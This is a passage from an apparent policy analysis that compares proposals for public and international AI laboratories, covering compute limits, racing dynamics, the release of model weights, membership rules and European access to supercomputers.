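| Years since the limit was set | Limit if efficiency triples each year | Time on sixteen H100s | Limit if efficiency rises sixfold each year | Time on sixteen H100s |
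|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1 week |

Hausenloy and colleagues published their proposal three years ago, in October 2023. On the slower trend, the limit should have fallen since then by a factor of 27, and a small company could reach it in two months with half a million dollars of equipment. On the faster trend, it should have fallen by a factor of 216, to about twice what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and medium-sized firms as well as a few dozen large developers. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers,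 and that nobody should want to.

Keeping the limit at 10^24 FLOP would not work either. On the threefold trend, that much compute now achieves what 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP did in October 2023, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. Anyone could legally train a model as good as the ones MAGIC was supposed to start its research with.

These figures are rough, because the threefold trend is an average and some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones. A moratorium might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. A regulator might get little warning of the next such jump.

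MAGIC's research could make the problem worse if it leaked. Hausenloy and colleagues say one way to make AI safer is to get the same ability from a smaller black box, meaning a model whose workings nobody understands. Other developers could apply that method to their largest models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

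Miotti would let MAGIC decide when to lower the limit. A limit that is too high could let somebody build AGI outside MAGIC, and one that is too low would delay safe work. (*Taking control* mistakenly swaps these two effects.) MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest, since a lower limit would leave it with fewer competitors. An independent body might be better, although it would need MAGIC's experts to tell it how fast algorithms were improving.

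### Whether another laboratory speeds up the race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among American AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A new public laboratory adds one more participant that has to agree to hold back.

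How much pressure a new laboratory puts on the leading companies depends on how close it gets to the frontier. A laboratory a year behind them would give them little reason to hurry. EFAI, the new European laboratory, would put even less pressure on them if it sticks to new lines of research. The bridge powers blueprint could add more pressure, because Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to produce frontier models. Their reasons include economic competitiveness and national security, which the present competitors also give as reasons for racing.

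Public-interest advocates could reply that their laboratory would compete on trustworthiness and push the others to improve. Anthropic has tried something similar as a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He later said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

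Amodei has an obvious interest in giving this account, but the two claims are compatible, since a careful newcomer may improve its rivals' habits and still make them hurry. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, which suggests that Anthropic's example had not been enough. A public laboratory might find it easier to stop because it would have no shareholders. But governments that had spent billions to catch up would be unhappy if their laboratory deliberately fell behind.

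The opposite argument is that a joint laboratory gives governments a reason to stop racing. A government that expects another country to build AGI first may fear losing all influence over it. If it has a share in the project that builds AGI first, it has less to fear and less reason to start its own. This is plausible for Germany or Japan, which MacAskill would make founding members. It is less convincing for China, which he would invite to join but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would not accept that. The Chinese government would face a rival project in which the United States held a majority of the votes and training runs were much larger than before. It could reasonably conclude that it had to speed up.

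Countries could also use the prospect of a new laboratory to bargain for a joint one. MacAskill suggests that other democracies could threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI" unless the United States let them into an international project, and could even threaten to cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China. These threats are alarming in a plan meant to reduce risk, and if the United States refused anyway, those democracies would have a frontier laboratory and strong reasons to use it. A safer option he offers is to buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. He admits that many of these demands look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close.

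A joint laboratory therefore seems likely to reduce racing only if it comes with a limit that binds the countries most likely to race. The laboratory would help by giving those countries a reason to accept the limit. This raises the question of how much governments could achieve with a limit alone.

### Limits without a laboratory

Miotti had already drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues have since drafted a much more detailed agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. No one would be exempt. A joint development project under global monitoring appears only as one condition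 governments might set for lifting the ban, perhaps decades later.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues addresses two weaknesses in MAGIC's plan. MAGIC concentrates on cloud companies and the supply of new chips, while Scher and colleagues would also have intelligence agencies and police find existing chips. They argue that the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, even if those are a small share of the world's stock. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, because no current technology can verify remotely what a chip is doing.

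Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because such research makes the limit less effective over time. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary intelligence work. Developers with permission to train medium-sized models would have to use approved methods. These rules would make the limit last longer, but they would also heavily restrict research. EFAI could probably do much of its work below MAGIC's limits, whereas its plan to fund new learning methods might be illegal at any scale under the MIRI agreement.

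The authors accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they do not think a partial version would last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries paused, they would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. MacAskill, who values even short pauses, might still think six months worthwhile, but someone who expects the safety problem to take decades would not.

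Delay also makes the agreement harder to enforce. The agreement limits training, on the assumption that nobody has yet built a dangerous model. Once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, Scher and colleagues write, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive inspections. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI systems are starting to improve AI across the industry, though not yet on their own, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. If he is right, governments may already need those inspections.

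Belfield's plan would not ban training runs of any size. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had confirmed that they regulated frontier AI properly. He would build it up in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
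2. Each owner is responsible for the chip until the next one takes over, and inspectors carry out random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features. A chip might have to answer a coded message, for example, so that the delay gave away roughly where it was, or it might stop working without regular permission.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part.

A country could not stockpile chips and ignore the plan's rules, because chips go out of date within a few years. The plan also needs the active support of only a few governments, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield admits it would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into algorithms that need fewer chips. Countries without access might also resent it, as some resent the nuclear treaty it imitates. He says the case for all his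 proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, so they still face the problem in the table.

He also proposes a joint laboratory, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. It would be a separate institution and would take over the remaining frontier projects only at a late stage. Governments could adopt his chip agreement without ever building the laboratory.

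The proposals of 2026 are more modest. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the speed of progress across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

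The American government had already shown that it could hold back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. So a government can act against companies in its own territory without a treaty or a new laboratory. But these measures affected finished models, and the MAGIC proposal is concerned with what happens while a model is still in training.

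Amodei's September plan comes closer to that concern. It has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the results.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they go. Some of this would need government support, because it might otherwise be illegal.
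3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His evaluators resemble the inspectors who might make a single laboratory unnecessary, but their job is to check and report. The three steps don't give them the power to stop a training run, which the MAGIC paper considers essential.

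Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. The governments were less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. These restrictions may protect the American lead long enough for companies to slow down, but they give the Chinese government little reason to help with his third step.

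In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went on to propose principles for AI legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a law that only required other companies to meet them would not satisfy him.

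## Which models, data and results are published

A laboratory that builds frontier models has to decide what to give away. "Open" can refer to any of four things:

1. Weights. Publishing them gives away the model itself.
2. Training data. Researchers who have it can see what the model learned from and, for example, whether it had already seen the answers to a test.
3. Code. Training code shows how the developers built the model, and inference code runs it.
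4. Research findings. A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and other developers can apply it to models of their own.

A developer can publish one of these and keep the rest private. Most companies that release weights keep their training data private, so outsiders can use the model but can't check what went into it. A developer can also keep all four private and sell access to the model through an API.

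LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* describes an open-source release as including the data, both kinds of code and the trained model. Most of the proposals are less specific.

| Proposal | Weights | Training data | Code | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's facility | Open to everyone | Open to researchers | Open to everyone | Open to everyone, including results from high-risk laboratories |
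| CLAIRE and euRobotics' moonshot | Not specified | Large collections at a central facility, some of them sensitive; no rule on publication | Not specified | Visiting researchers take their expertise home; no rule on publication |
| MAGIC | Inside a sealed facility; members may later deploy systems that MAGIC considers safe | Not specified | Not specified | Available to members after vetting |
| CFG blueprint | Open at first, with restrictions as models become more dangerous | Some datasets open to academics | Not specified | Open unless there is a security reason for secrecy |
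| Intelsat for AGI | Secret unless a two-thirds majority votes for release | Not specified | Property of the project | Property of the project |

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of CLAIRE supported LAION's letter, according to LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). But the moonshot that CLAIRE and euRobotics proposed six months later doesn't mention publishing weights or code. One of its aims is to bring critical technology under "European democratic control". That is hard to combine with open weights, because once a European laboratory publishes a model, an American company can alter and sell it without the consent of European voters.

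The moonshot's central facility would also hold sensitive data. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so publishing the weights of a model trained on patients' records might reveal some of those records. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that its laboratory might build a European health dataset, for example, and would require that nobody could infer personal data from it. This requirement would make both the dataset and any model trained on it much easier to share.

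Openness also gives governments less reason to pay. A country that can download the results for free doesn't need to join to get them, yet the Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists datasets and research, along with dividends, among the benefits that would make the laboratory a worthwhile investment. CERN has the same problem, but its members still fund it, perhaps because they also want their scientists to use its accelerators.

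### LAION's open models and secured laboratories

In LAION's petition, Schuhmann and colleagues make one exception to openness. Their proposed facility would include safety laboratories with security levels like those in biology, which range from level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola. Internationally known experts would study high-risk AI developments there, under rules set by democratic institutions, and design timely countermeasures. The petition does not specify how many levels there would be or which systems would belong in each.

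The results of this research would still be public. In biology, a secure laboratory contains the virus but not the knowledge of how to make it more dangerous. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. A safety laboratory that discovered how to get a model to help with a weapon would also face the choice of whether to publish the details, but LAION's rule doesn't allow withholding them. Computer security researchers often tell the developer first and publish once there is a fix. That works less well for a model whose weights are already public, because many users will never install the fix.

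The exception is also narrower than it looks. The safety laboratories would study developments that "broad scientific consensus" expects to do significant harm, and in its later letter LAION uses the same test to decide which systems belong in a secured environment. AI researchers rarely agree about such harms, as the argument over a moratorium showed when LAION launched its petition. LAION's facility would probably publish its models before a consensus formed.

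LAION doesn't explain what would happen to a model that did badly in the secured environment. Presumably the laboratory would not publish it. But then someone would need the authority to block publication, and LAION would have to accept that some public models should stay closed.

### Why publication is hard to reverse

A company that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse, add filters and switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two of its models in 2026. Once people have their own copies of the weights, they can keep running the model, leave out the filters or retrain it so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

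LAION replies that researchers and public authorities will find an open model's faults sooner and can prepare countermeasures before anyone gets hurt. This is a good answer for faults that nobody wants. If an open model misreads some patients' scans, a hospital using it will want to know and will install a better version.

This answer is weaker for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep using the old version, even if researchers have described its dangers. The research can still help potential victims, for instance by showing software companies which vulnerabilities to fix, but only if they can act quickly enough.

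Outside researchers can also scrutinize a model without its weights being published to everyone. A public laboratory could give the weights to independent researchers first and wait for their findings, and LAION's secured environment would do roughly this for the most dangerous systems. This would keep much of the safety benefit of openness, but it wouldn't help a small business that needs the weights to avoid depending on a large company. LAION's case for open weights is therefore strongest as an argument about independence, though the petition and the letter both also use it as an argument about safety.

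The two camps also use the word "security" differently. In LAION's letter, open models improve security because a hospital or ministry can adapt one without sending private data to a company. In the MAGIC proposal, security means that no outsider can get hold of the model. A government that wanted both would have to decide which of its models to publish.

### What MAGIC would hold back

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to check everything before it leaves the facility. One check would cover research findings, which could strengthen other developers' largest models if they leaked, and another would cover products such as medical advances.

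That check would be difficult. To find out how much a method would strengthen a very large model, the vetters might have to try it on one, but MAGIC is supposed to avoid building such models until it can prove them safe. They could extrapolate from smaller models, but they might be wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who the vetters would be or how certain they would have to be, and cautious vetters would keep almost everything secret when unsure.

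Secrecy would also hinder safety work. Companies would still build models below MAGIC's limits, but they could not use safer methods that MAGIC kept secret. Hausenloy and colleagues expect outside researchers to continue working on fundamental safety problems, such as understanding what happens inside a model or proving that it will stay within set bounds. Those researchers might spend years on questions that MAGIC had already answered. Hausenloy and colleagues knowingly accept somewhat slower safety research to reduce the risk of a leak.

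The products might be easier to release. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to begin with narrow systems for science, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they mention a cure for cancer as a possible result. A scientific discovery is easy to copy, so every member could have it. However, a discovery in biology may also help somebody make a weapon, so even these results would need careful checking.

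MAGIC might not be able to keep its secrets, even though its scientists would work in separate groups, on computers with no internet connection, and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can stay secret, but the Soviet Union had spies inside it and tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. A finding that a scientist can memorise is also harder to guard than weights, which are very large files that somebody has to copy.

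MacAskill's draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI, written for Forethought, would allow the project to publish model weights as a "major decision", which requires a two-thirds majority. But the project's purpose is to build "secure" models, which he defines partly as models that nobody can realistically alter into unsafe ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to retrain it, so with current methods an advanced model would stop meeting this definition as soon as the project published it. The vote may therefore matter only for weaker models, or if somebody invents weights that resist tampering. The founding members would hold the encrypted weights in parts, and other countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access through an API, without their own copies of the models.

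### Three stages between open and closed

In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) try to combine LAION's openness with some of MAGIC's caution. The laboratory would start by publishing its models and restrict access as they became more dangerous. This release plan draws on a study of open-source AI by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

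| Stage | Who has the weights | Who can use the model | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone | From the start |
| Licensing | Qualified firms that help pay for the research | Those firms and their customers | When publishing the weights would be too dangerous |
| Direct service | Only the laboratory | People and firms that use the laboratory's own servers | When a model's abilities raise extreme security concerns |

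These stages depend on how dangerous each model is, so the laboratory could publish a small model and withhold its largest. It would define the thresholds in a "Safety and Security Framework". For example, if a model passed a set level of ability in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, the laboratory might need closer monitoring and better protection against theft. The laboratory's leaders and an expert board would write the framework, and the member governments would approve it.

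The blueprint doesn't define any of the thresholds, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model is "too dangerous" or raises "extreme security concerns". Petropoulos and colleagues also leave open which tests the laboratory would use, what makes a firm "qualified" and how a licensed firm would have to protect the weights. As a starting point they suggest the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a laboratory meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies would begin with their ideas about what is dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues find it telling that the most advanced frameworks are voluntary and come from industry.

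Licensing may be the weakest of the three stages. If ten firms receive a model's weights, a thief can try any of them or the laboratory, and the weights are only as secure as the least careful of the eleven. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A medium-sized software firm that had licensed the model might not get such help, even if the laboratory did. A single thief could then publish the weights, which would in effect make the model open.

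The stages also give the laboratory a financial reason to call its models dangerous. It would earn little from models it gave away, whereas licensed firms would help fund its research. Petropoulos and colleagues think direct service could bring in more than the research costs, and that the surplus might be shared among the member countries, which would also approve the thresholds. The expert board would be independent of the laboratory's director, which should help, but it would only advise on release decisions.

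Financial incentives could also discourage the laboratory from moving from the second stage to the third. Elsewhere, the blueprint favours having the laboratory license its closed models rather than serve them itself, so that it can concentrate on research. To move to the third stage, it would have to set up a product team and perhaps disappoint firms that had paid for licences. It would probably have to do this in a hurry, just after discovering that its newest model was exceptionally dangerous.

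A bigger difficulty is that the laboratory can't withdraw a model after open release. If it later finds that the model can help people make weapons, it can only restrict the next one, whereas it can still publish a harmless model after holding it back for a few months. This suggests reversing the two stages for each new model, starting on the laboratory's own servers and moving to open release once outside experts have had time to test it. Start-ups would wait longer for the weights, but the laboratory could correct most of its mistakes.

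The blueprint has firmer rules on disclosing information than on releasing model weights. It calls for public safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of what models can do, including models still in training. A programme could be closed if its staff hid information without a clear security reason. The public would therefore learn something about models whose weights are not released. MAGIC has no similar rule.

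In a 2024 report that preceded the blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations judged that the models of the time were probably safe to leave open, but that some future ones might not be. It cited a US government study that had found too little evidence either to justify substantial restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. The Centre recommended that the laboratory mostly build on companies' open models if these kept up with the best closed ones, because training its own from scratch would duplicate a lot of work. If the next generation of models could help people design biological weapons, the Centre thought governments should restrict open releases and the laboratory should develop closed models itself.

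That judgement about safety is now two years old, and open models have become much more capable.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. On its index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points. The two estimates are too close to show that open models are falling further behind.

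The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a test of how well models understand photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

These figures may be too low, because developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. Private tests are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared the two kinds and concluded that public tests make the gap look almost half as large as it is. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. But the post acknowledges that its data are imperfect. Private testers may also rent an open model from a company that runs it badly, which would make open models look worse than they are.

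Estimates of the lag also depend on the method. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) takes an open model's release date and counts back to the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. By this measure GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that scored 51, was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But that is only the lag at a score of 51. The best closed model in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to match it.

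A score also doesn't show whether people can do useful work with a model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI consultancy SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. By August 2026 they thought two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They say "many of the same tasks", so there may still be a few important ones that only closed models can do.

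### What a few months are worth

If these estimates are roughly right, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model secret delays the danger by about four to eight months. After that, somebody else's open model can probably do much the same. A delay this short is likely to be more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Software companies can fix many security holes in four months, especially if the laboratory uses its model to help find them, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine against a new virus usually takes longer.

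MAGIC's secrets might last longer than these estimates, which are for a market where anyone may try to catch up. Under a moratorium, other developers could not legally train models that large. The benefit of MAGIC's secrecy therefore depends partly on its exclusive mandate. A European laboratory that copied the secrecy without the monopoly would still have most of the slowdown in research, but would delay competitors by only a few months.

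Keeping the weights secret may also not be enough to preserve the lead. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and could buy those answers through a laboratory's API. In the blueprint's third stage, the laboratory would therefore have to watch for competitors among its customers. MAGIC would have less trouble with this at first, because it would begin by sharing scientific results rather than access to a general-purpose model.

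The same lag makes openness less risky for a laboratory that isn't at the frontier. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another gives criminals little they couldn't already download. A laboratory that published the world's best model would remove the lag altogether. A sensible rule might be to publish weights once somebody else has released a model at least as good. The laboratory would have to compare dangerous abilities one by one, because two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in, say, biology.

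It would also have to act quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues expect a research programme to last five to seven years and to focus on spreading its results at the end. Five years is fifteen times the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports. By the end of the programme, the weights of a model from its first year would be safe to publish but of little use.

Under this rule, however, the laboratory would only publish weights no better than ones people already had. Public-interest advocates would have to explain why taxpayers should pay for them. They could answer that companies may stop releasing open models or attach conditions to them. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that Meta had already restricted the licence of its Llama 3.1 model in the EU.

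Public laboratories could also publish the training data and code that companies usually keep private. A researcher can use the weights of GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 to study how the model behaves, but needs the training data to find out why it learned to behave that way. Another public laboratory would need the training code to build its own version. LAION asked for both in 2023, and publishing them may now be a better reason to build a public laboratory than publishing weights.

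## Who may join, work there and use the computers

A country that joins a joint laboratory helps pay for it and run it. Many scientists would want just to work there, and many universities and companies just to use its computers. A laboratory can set stricter rules for one of these three roles than for another. CERN, for example, hosts scientists from far more countries than belong to it.

### Countries

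The moonshot that CLAIRE and euRobotics proposed in 2023 has hardly any membership rules. EU members would fund it together with associated countries, which take part in EU research programmes from outside the EU. Canada, Japan and possibly the United States could also join. Including the United States is odd, because the project is meant to free Europe from American systems. CLAIRE and euRobotics name both the United States and China as sources of the technology they want alternatives to, but they don't suggest China as a partner. LAION's petition invites any "willing" country, but Schuhmann and colleagues want democratically elected institutions in the participating countries to oversee the facility, which would be difficult for China.

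In their blueprint for the Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the founding members be the EU, the other European Economic Area countries (such as Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The last three can afford to contribute and have major AI hubs in London, Zurich and Toronto. Later members could be full or partial. Full members would vote, pay substantially more and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud.

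Governments may reasonably doubt that partial membership is worth the fee. The laboratory would publish much of its less sensitive research anyway, and Petropoulos and colleagues would also let universities and businesses from non-member countries into some programmes.

Their membership rules warn against sensitive technology reaching "geopolitical competitors", without naming China. Members might also have to meet standards on democracy and human rights, which would rule China out. The laboratory could turn away a company from a full member country if it had worrying ties to a government the members didn't trust. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access and finally its membership, though this wouldn't recover what it had already given away.

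In his sketch for Forethought, MacAskill chooses founding countries for what they can offer in negotiations. The United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become non-founding members, as could the EU and companies worth more than $1 trillion. He says the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI.

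China's position in this plan is awkward. MacAskill encourages it to join, but in the same sketch he tells the United States that the project could help cut off chips to countries that break the rules, and names China and Russia as possible examples.

Of the proposals compared here, MAGIC, the proposed monopoly on advanced AI, gives China the largest role. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion it together and promise early on that every other country may take part. Because wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, as many countries as possible would stop training advanced models, but only a carefully chosen group of scientists would work inside the facility. Countries without scientists there would still have reason to sign, because they would get a share of the benefits and protection from a catastrophe.

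This would work well for a country like Kenya, which has no frontier developers to give up. It would be harder for the two champions, because each would want enough of its own people inside to be sure the other was not taking over the project, and would suspect the other's people of spying. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, perhaps Singapore, which has good relations with both. The host country's police would then guard the building, but the champions would still have to agree on whose scientists could see the most advanced models.

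A public-interest lab such as CLAIRE can manage without China, since its purpose is to supply its own members. If it published its weights, Chinese developers could use them anyway. MAGIC would have to include China, because it could not have a monopoly while one of the two leading AI powers stayed outside.

### People

At the moonshot's central facility, people would stay for a fixed time and then take their expertise and contacts home. This should make recruitment easier in one respect, because researchers could keep their university posts. It also makes the laboratory more attractive to countries that don't host it. For example, a university in Ljubljana would lose a good researcher for two years and get back someone who knew how to train large models.

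The disadvantage is that departing team members would keep taking practical experience with them, and much of the success of a large training run depends on that experience. CLAIRE and euRobotics would have experts on site to maintain, expand and use the equipment, which would help. Petropoulos and colleagues go further and think that building large models needs dedicated teams who work together for a long time, although they would use networks of outside partners for much of the research.

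They also worry about pay. The EU's AI Office struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff, whereas Britain's AI Safety Institute overcame bureaucratic obstacles quickly. They therefore want a legal form that lets the laboratory set its own salaries and hire from anywhere. A fixed-term visitor on a university salary might learn a great deal and then join a company instead of going home, which would still spread knowledge, but not to the people who had paid for it.

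MAGIC's selectors would weigh each candidate's expertise, conflicts of interest, security risk and nationality. Recruits would face background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent the monitoring of nuclear facility scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Recruits would also have to accept MAGIC's secrecy rules: separate compartments, non-disclosure agreements and non-compete clauses that ruled out similar work afterwards.

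A laboratory that copied MAGIC's staff rules without its monopoly would probably recruit badly, as few researchers would accept those rules if they could do the same work at a company for more money. The monopoly might make them acceptable, because anyone who wanted to work legally on the most advanced models would have to work at MAGIC. The non-compete clause would still be a serious deterrent. A young researcher who joined and disliked the job might have to leave the field, since even building smaller models at a company could count as similar work.

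The same rules meant to keep knowledge from leaving the laboratory would also keep it from spreading between groups inside. If one group found that a safety method failed, another might go on using it without knowing. Somebody would need access to work across the groups, and that person would be the most valuable target for a spy.

Vetting would be hardest for an international staff. A background check depends on records in the candidate's own country, so American officials checking a Chinese scientist would need help from the Chinese government, and vice versa. Hausenloy and colleagues say researchers might not all need to move to one site, because much of the work can be done remotely. That is difficult to reconcile with computers that have no internet connection.

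MacAskill's project would avoid part of the recruitment problem by contracting development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which already employ the people it needs. He also thinks some of the best researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project, and that making it international would help recruit them and persuade them to accept strict security. This seems plausible for people who fear what one government might do with AGI. But his project would do little to train researchers in smaller member countries, which is the main attraction of CLAIRE's exchanges.

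### Sharing the computers

LAION's facility would be a platform for researchers and institutions worldwide, with at least 100,000 accelerators. That sounds like plenty, but it depends on what they want to do. Assume, as before, that each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then:

- The whole machine could repeat GPT-4's training, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in under five days.
- A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would occupy it for about 15 months.
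- Divided into grants of 50,000 GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour, a year's capacity would supply about 17,500 projects.

A laboratory therefore could not both train frontier models and serve thousands of visitors. Petropoulos and colleagues would put their own programmes first and rent out computing power only when there was some to spare. In some versions of MAGIC, outside users could work remotely on a "compute bank", whose operators would monitor what they did.

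Europe already shares such machines through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers and gives out time on them. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), it has 37 participating states and has selected 19 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers suited to AI with data, training and technical support. The largest should have around 25,000 advanced AI chips each.

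According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC controls 35% to 50% of the time on each of its machines, depending on the type. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives up to 30% of that share to companies' AI projects and up to 25% to AI for science. So on a machine where EuroHPC controls half the time, companies' AI projects can get at most 15% of the total and AI for science at most 12.5%.

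The table shows the main routes. It draws on EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). The ten-day figure comes from Granted, a grants directory that copies official notices.

| Route | Who applies | How much they get | Who or what decides | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
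| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and beginners from industry | A small amount for one to three months | First come, first served, after checks on eligibility and technical fit | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups that have used supercomputers before | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months | First come, first served | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with bigger projects | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | A panel of experts, with two deadlines a month | 10 working days after the deadline |
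| AI for Science | Universities, research institutes, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research | Six months of access | Expert reviewers, who judge excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation | Up to a month after the deadline |

These AI routes are quick by the standards of public science. Researchers who want the largest allocations for traditional supercomputing wait up to six months for a decision, according to IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. The AI routes are faster partly because they rely on earlier funding decisions. Projects that already have EU research funding skip further evaluation and get priority, as do small firms with certain awards from the European Innovation Council. The drawback is that a researcher whose idea was rejected by one EU panel also gets lower priority for computers.

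EuroHPC JU gives free access to small AI firms and to scientists who win computing time. In return, it generally expects users to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a report. These general duties don't include publishing the model, so a start-up can train one on public computers and keep the weights private. That is good for European business but isn't what LAION wants.

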